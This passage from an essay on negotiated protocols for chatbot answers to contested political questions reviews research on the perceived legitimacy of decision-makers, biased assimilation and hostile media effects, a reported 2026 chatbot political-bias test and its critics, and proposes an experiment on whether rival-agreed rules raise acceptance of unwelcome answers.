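In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger experiment that comes closer to the fifth premise. They asked 3,000 Americans to suppose that they disagreed with a jury's decision about whether online content was harmfully misleading, and to rate the jury from 1 to 7. Each participant rated 20 juries.

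| Who decides | Average legitimacy |
|---|---|
| 30 laypeople, nationally representative, qualified, with discussion | 4.21 |
| Three experts on the subject, no discussion | 4.17 |
| 30 laypeople, politically balanced, qualified, with discussion | 4.15 |
| Three laypeople, politically balanced | 3.61 |
| Three laypeople, nationally representative | 3.45 |
| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| The head of the company | 2.79 |
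| A coin flip | 2.78 |

Political balance raised legitimacy a little in the smallest juries and not at all in the best ones. Increasing a jury from three members to 30 raised its legitimacy, but going from 30 to 3,000 added nothing. Requiring jurors to pass a test of news knowledge and reasoning also helped. Discussion helped in most cases, but it made almost no difference in small, politically balanced juries with no test, perhaps because people expect three partisans to argue without making progress. The draft voter ID protocol has 20 labelers per answer but no test or discussion, so this evidence suggests it leaves out two inexpensive improvements.

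Democrats preferred the best expert panel to the best lay jury, while Republicans preferred the lay jury. But Republicans rated experts above a basic lay jury and valued knowledge in jurors, so Martel and colleagues suspect that Republicans object to who the experts are rather than to expertise. A protocol could satisfy both parties by combining experts each side chose with a large group of qualified laypeople.

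These differences are large compared with Esaiasson's. The gap between subject experts and the head of the company is 1.4 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study's design probably inflates this gap, because participants compared one jury after another and never saw a decision. Ordinarily, people see the decision and seldom think about the jury.

It is still encouraging that the head of the company was rated no higher than a coin flip, because a developer's management has the final say over today's chatbots. Distrust of that management extends beyond conservatives. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes liberal alarm about Silicon Valley executives' close relationship with the Trump administration. But the low rating for algorithms is a bad sign, because a chatbot is an algorithm. Martel and colleagues hope that training algorithms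 to standards set by trusted panels would give the algorithms some of the panels' legitimacy, but they didn't test this.

### Community Notes and citizens' assemblies

Community Notes already publishes judgments that appeal to people who usually disagree. In 2024, Chiara Drolsbach, Kirill Solovev and Nicolas Pröllochs reported an experiment in which 1,810 Americans saw social media posts with either a community note or a simple label calling the post misleading. People on both the left and the right trusted the notes more. The researchers attribute this mainly to the explanations in the notes rather than greater trust in community fact-checkers. Martel and colleagues also cite research in which warning labels worked better when they credited professional fact-checkers rather than ordinary users. So a chatbot that explained what GAO counted in Kansas might gain more trust than one that mentioned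 who had approved its rules.

Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study an issue and make recommendations, resemble a negotiated protocol in that nearly everyone affected is absent. In 2004, an assembly of 160 citizens in British Columbia recommended a new voting system. About 58% of voters supported it in a referendum the next year, just short of the required 60%, but only 39% did in a second referendum in 2009. Surveys in 2005 found that voters who knew about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal. This is modest evidence that the assembly's reputation helped, since people who follow politics differ from others in many ways. The surveys also don't show whether opponents of the new system would have accepted it.

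Two of Esaiasson's experiments, with 472 students in total, come closer to that question. The researchers varied whether the representatives who made a decision had been elected or chosen by lottery. This had no detectable effect on acceptance (at most 0.04), while getting the preferred result raised acceptance by 0.39 in one experiment and 0.20 in the other. Unlike members of a real assembly, these representatives didn't spend months studying the issue. Still, the results give little reason to think that changing how negotiators are chosen would persuade the losers to accept the result.

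### How people judge unwelcome evidence

Biased assimilation is the tendency to examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper described two studies on whether the death penalty deters murder to 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighboring states with and without it. The researchers had invented both studies, and they varied across students which one supported deterrence and which contradicted it. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing, whichever method it used. The students' complaints, such as a poor choice of states, resembled critics' complaints about GAO's report on voter ID.

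A 1984 follow-up found that telling people to be fair and unbiased did little to reduce the bias. Asking them whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result largely removed it. Negotiators who settle their standards of evidence before the freeze have to do something similar, at least for studies whose results they don't know, but a user who sees only the finished answer does not.

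People on opposing sides can also both see a balanced source as biased against them, which is called the hostile media effect. Robert Vallone, Ross and Lepper demonstrated this in 1985 with American television reports on the 1982 massacre of Palestinians in Beirut. Pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students each thought the reports favored the other side. If the effect were as strong for chatbots, a perfectly balanced one would get complaints from both sides, and the organizations that signed the protocol would hear them first.

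Surveys of chatbots' perceived slant suggest that the hostile media effect is weaker for chatbots. The effect would have led Democrats to see the models as leaning right, but they mostly agreed with Republicans that the models leaned left. PARETO's participants on both sides also gave balanced answers fairly high approval. However, the effect is strongest among people who are deeply involved in an issue, who are also the most likely to complain publicly.

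### The Washington Post's test and its critics

In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to popular chatbots and classified each answer by whether it gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Fox News reported that ChatGPT had shown "left-leaning bias 80% of the time" (Wulfsohn 2026, *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*). That figure was the share of answers that gave only the left-leaning argument. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left-leaning argument in 43% of its answers and both sides in the other 57%. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, made left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, notes that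 Gemini did better, offering both perspectives.

Critics attacked the method after the results were published. The Post had told the chatbots to answer in at most 30 words and at a ninth-grade level, which leaves little room to present a second side. It had also counted as right-leaning some positions that most Republicans reject, such as using the military to conquer territory for resources. One critic reran the test with the Post's instructions, got similar results, and then changed the instructions step by step. The table shows how often each model gave only left-leaning arguments.

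| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Rerun without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The critic has a good case on the word limit, since few people ask for a political answer in 30 words. But the critic also made choices after seeing the Post's results. A question counted as fringe unless at least 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one, and a different cut-off would have given a different figure. The graders were models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chatbots were being tested. On a stricter measure, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions showed some preference for the left. Another critic made nearly the opposite complaint, that a chatbot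 could pass the Post's test by mentioning both sides every time, even if it always recommended the left-wing policy.

So a conservative can cite 80%, a liberal can cite 16%, and both can defend their number. If representatives of both sides had agreed on the word limit, the questions and the measure before the Post ran the test, it would have been harder for either side to pick the figure it liked afterward. Most people would never read a protocol, but it may most realistically influence them through the organizations they listen to, which would find it embarrassing to attack rules they had signed. Many critics would have signed nothing, and the protocol wouldn't stop them from attacking it.

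### People without a seat at the table

A protocol could win wide acceptance and still treat some people unfairly. Nobody elected the two organizations in the voter ID example. If the developer invites them, it can choose the advocates it expects to be easiest to deal with, and if they volunteer, the best-funded groups will probably come first. One remedy is to ask a random sample of each side's ordinary supporters whether they approve the text after hearing the arguments for and against it. If most opponents of ID laws reject a text after hearing it explained, their organization has a poor claim to have signed it for them, though its leaders might object that the sample doesn't understand the compromises.

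Small groups are harder to accommodate. Some Native Americans live on reservations without street addresses, so which IDs a law accepts matters especially to them, and a national organization might trade that interest away. More than a third of eligible Americans didn't vote in the 2024 presidential election, and they are less likely than voters to belong to any advocacy group. Giving every such group a seat and a veto would make agreement very unlikely. If each side independently had an 80% chance of signing, the chance that all would sign would be 64% with two sides but only 26% with six. A more practical protocol would include non-voters among the labelers and let small groups challenge factual answers under rule 5, but not veto the whole protocol.

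A more philosophical objection is that a bargain binds only those who agree to it, and nearly all of a chatbot's users had no part in this one. The best reply is that the protocol binds the developer, not the users, who can still disbelieve an answer or use another chatbot. They didn't consent to the developer's current rules either. This reply is fairly convincing for one product among many, but weaker if a few companies adopt the same protocol or a government requires it, because people then can't easily avoid the result. The rules would then need public authorization, as laws do, and not just the consent of two private organizations.

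The most serious objection is that rivals might agree on rules that disadvantage people both sides would be happy to ignore. In American presidential debates, the two major parties agreed on rules that kept competitors out. The League of Women Voters withdrew as a sponsor in 1988 because the two major campaigns had privately negotiated the terms, which the League called a fraud on the American voter. A commission founded by the chairs of the two parties took over. From 2000 it admitted only candidates with at least 15% support in national polls, and no candidate from outside the two parties took part in its debates after Ross Perot in 1992.

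Democratic and Republican negotiators could agree on unflattering answers about a small party, a foreign country or an unpopular religion. The lowest-side rule wouldn't prevent this, since both sides would approve. The protocol could cover only questions on which the two sides disagree, and give anyone described in an answer the right to dispute its facts before a neutral adjudicator. That right would help catch false claims about a third party, but not answers that were accurate and contemptuous. To catch those, the protocol would need labelers from the group being described, even if the two sides saw no reason to invite them.

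### An experiment on the fifth premise

Researchers could test much of this premise without training a chatbot. They would recruit supporters and opponents of photo ID requirements, record their positions, and show each person one short, accurate answer. It would report either GAO's turnout estimate for Kansas and Tennessee, which opponents would welcome, or the tiny share of ballots cast without ID in Michigan, which supporters would welcome.

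The researchers would also randomly vary what participants read about the rules behind the answer. A third would read that the company wrote them, a third that organizations from both sides agreed on them before anyone knew the answers, and a third that the same organizations agreed on them afterward. Comparing the last two groups would isolate the effect of agreeing in advance. To avoid deceiving participants, the researchers should have real organizations negotiate a few rules in each way.

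Participants would then rate how willing they were to accept the answer as a fair account of the evidence. They would also choose whether the same chatbot or a different one should answer their next question, because a choice with consequences is harder to fake than a rating. The most important comparison is how much more people accept an unwelcome answer when rivals set the rules beforehand than when the company wrote them.

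The study would have to be large. If acceptance is measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.3, a standard rule of thumb is that an 80% chance of detecting an effect d requires 16 × (0.3/d)² people per group. Detecting Esaiasson's median procedural effect of 0.04 would therefore require 900 people in each of the six groups, or 5,400 in total. An effect of 0.10 would require only 144 per group.

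Supporters and skeptics of negotiated protocols should agree beforehand on how large an effect would count as success. If welcome answers scored 0.34 higher than unwelcome ones for acceptance under the company's rules, and the negotiated rules raised acceptance of an unwelcome answer by 0.04, the protocol would close only about 12% of the gap. A skeptic could reasonably call that a failure, but a supporter could reply that 12% is worth having if it persists over hundreds of answers. To test whether it does, the researchers should also give some participants a month of answers, welcome and unwelcome, and measure their trust again at the end.

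Another variation would test the influence of leaders. After reading an unwelcome answer, some participants would see a statement from their own side's organization defending it, some would see one attacking it, and the rest would see neither. If the attack eliminated the benefit of the negotiated rules, an organization's signature would do little to win acceptance unless the organization also committed to defending the answers afterward.
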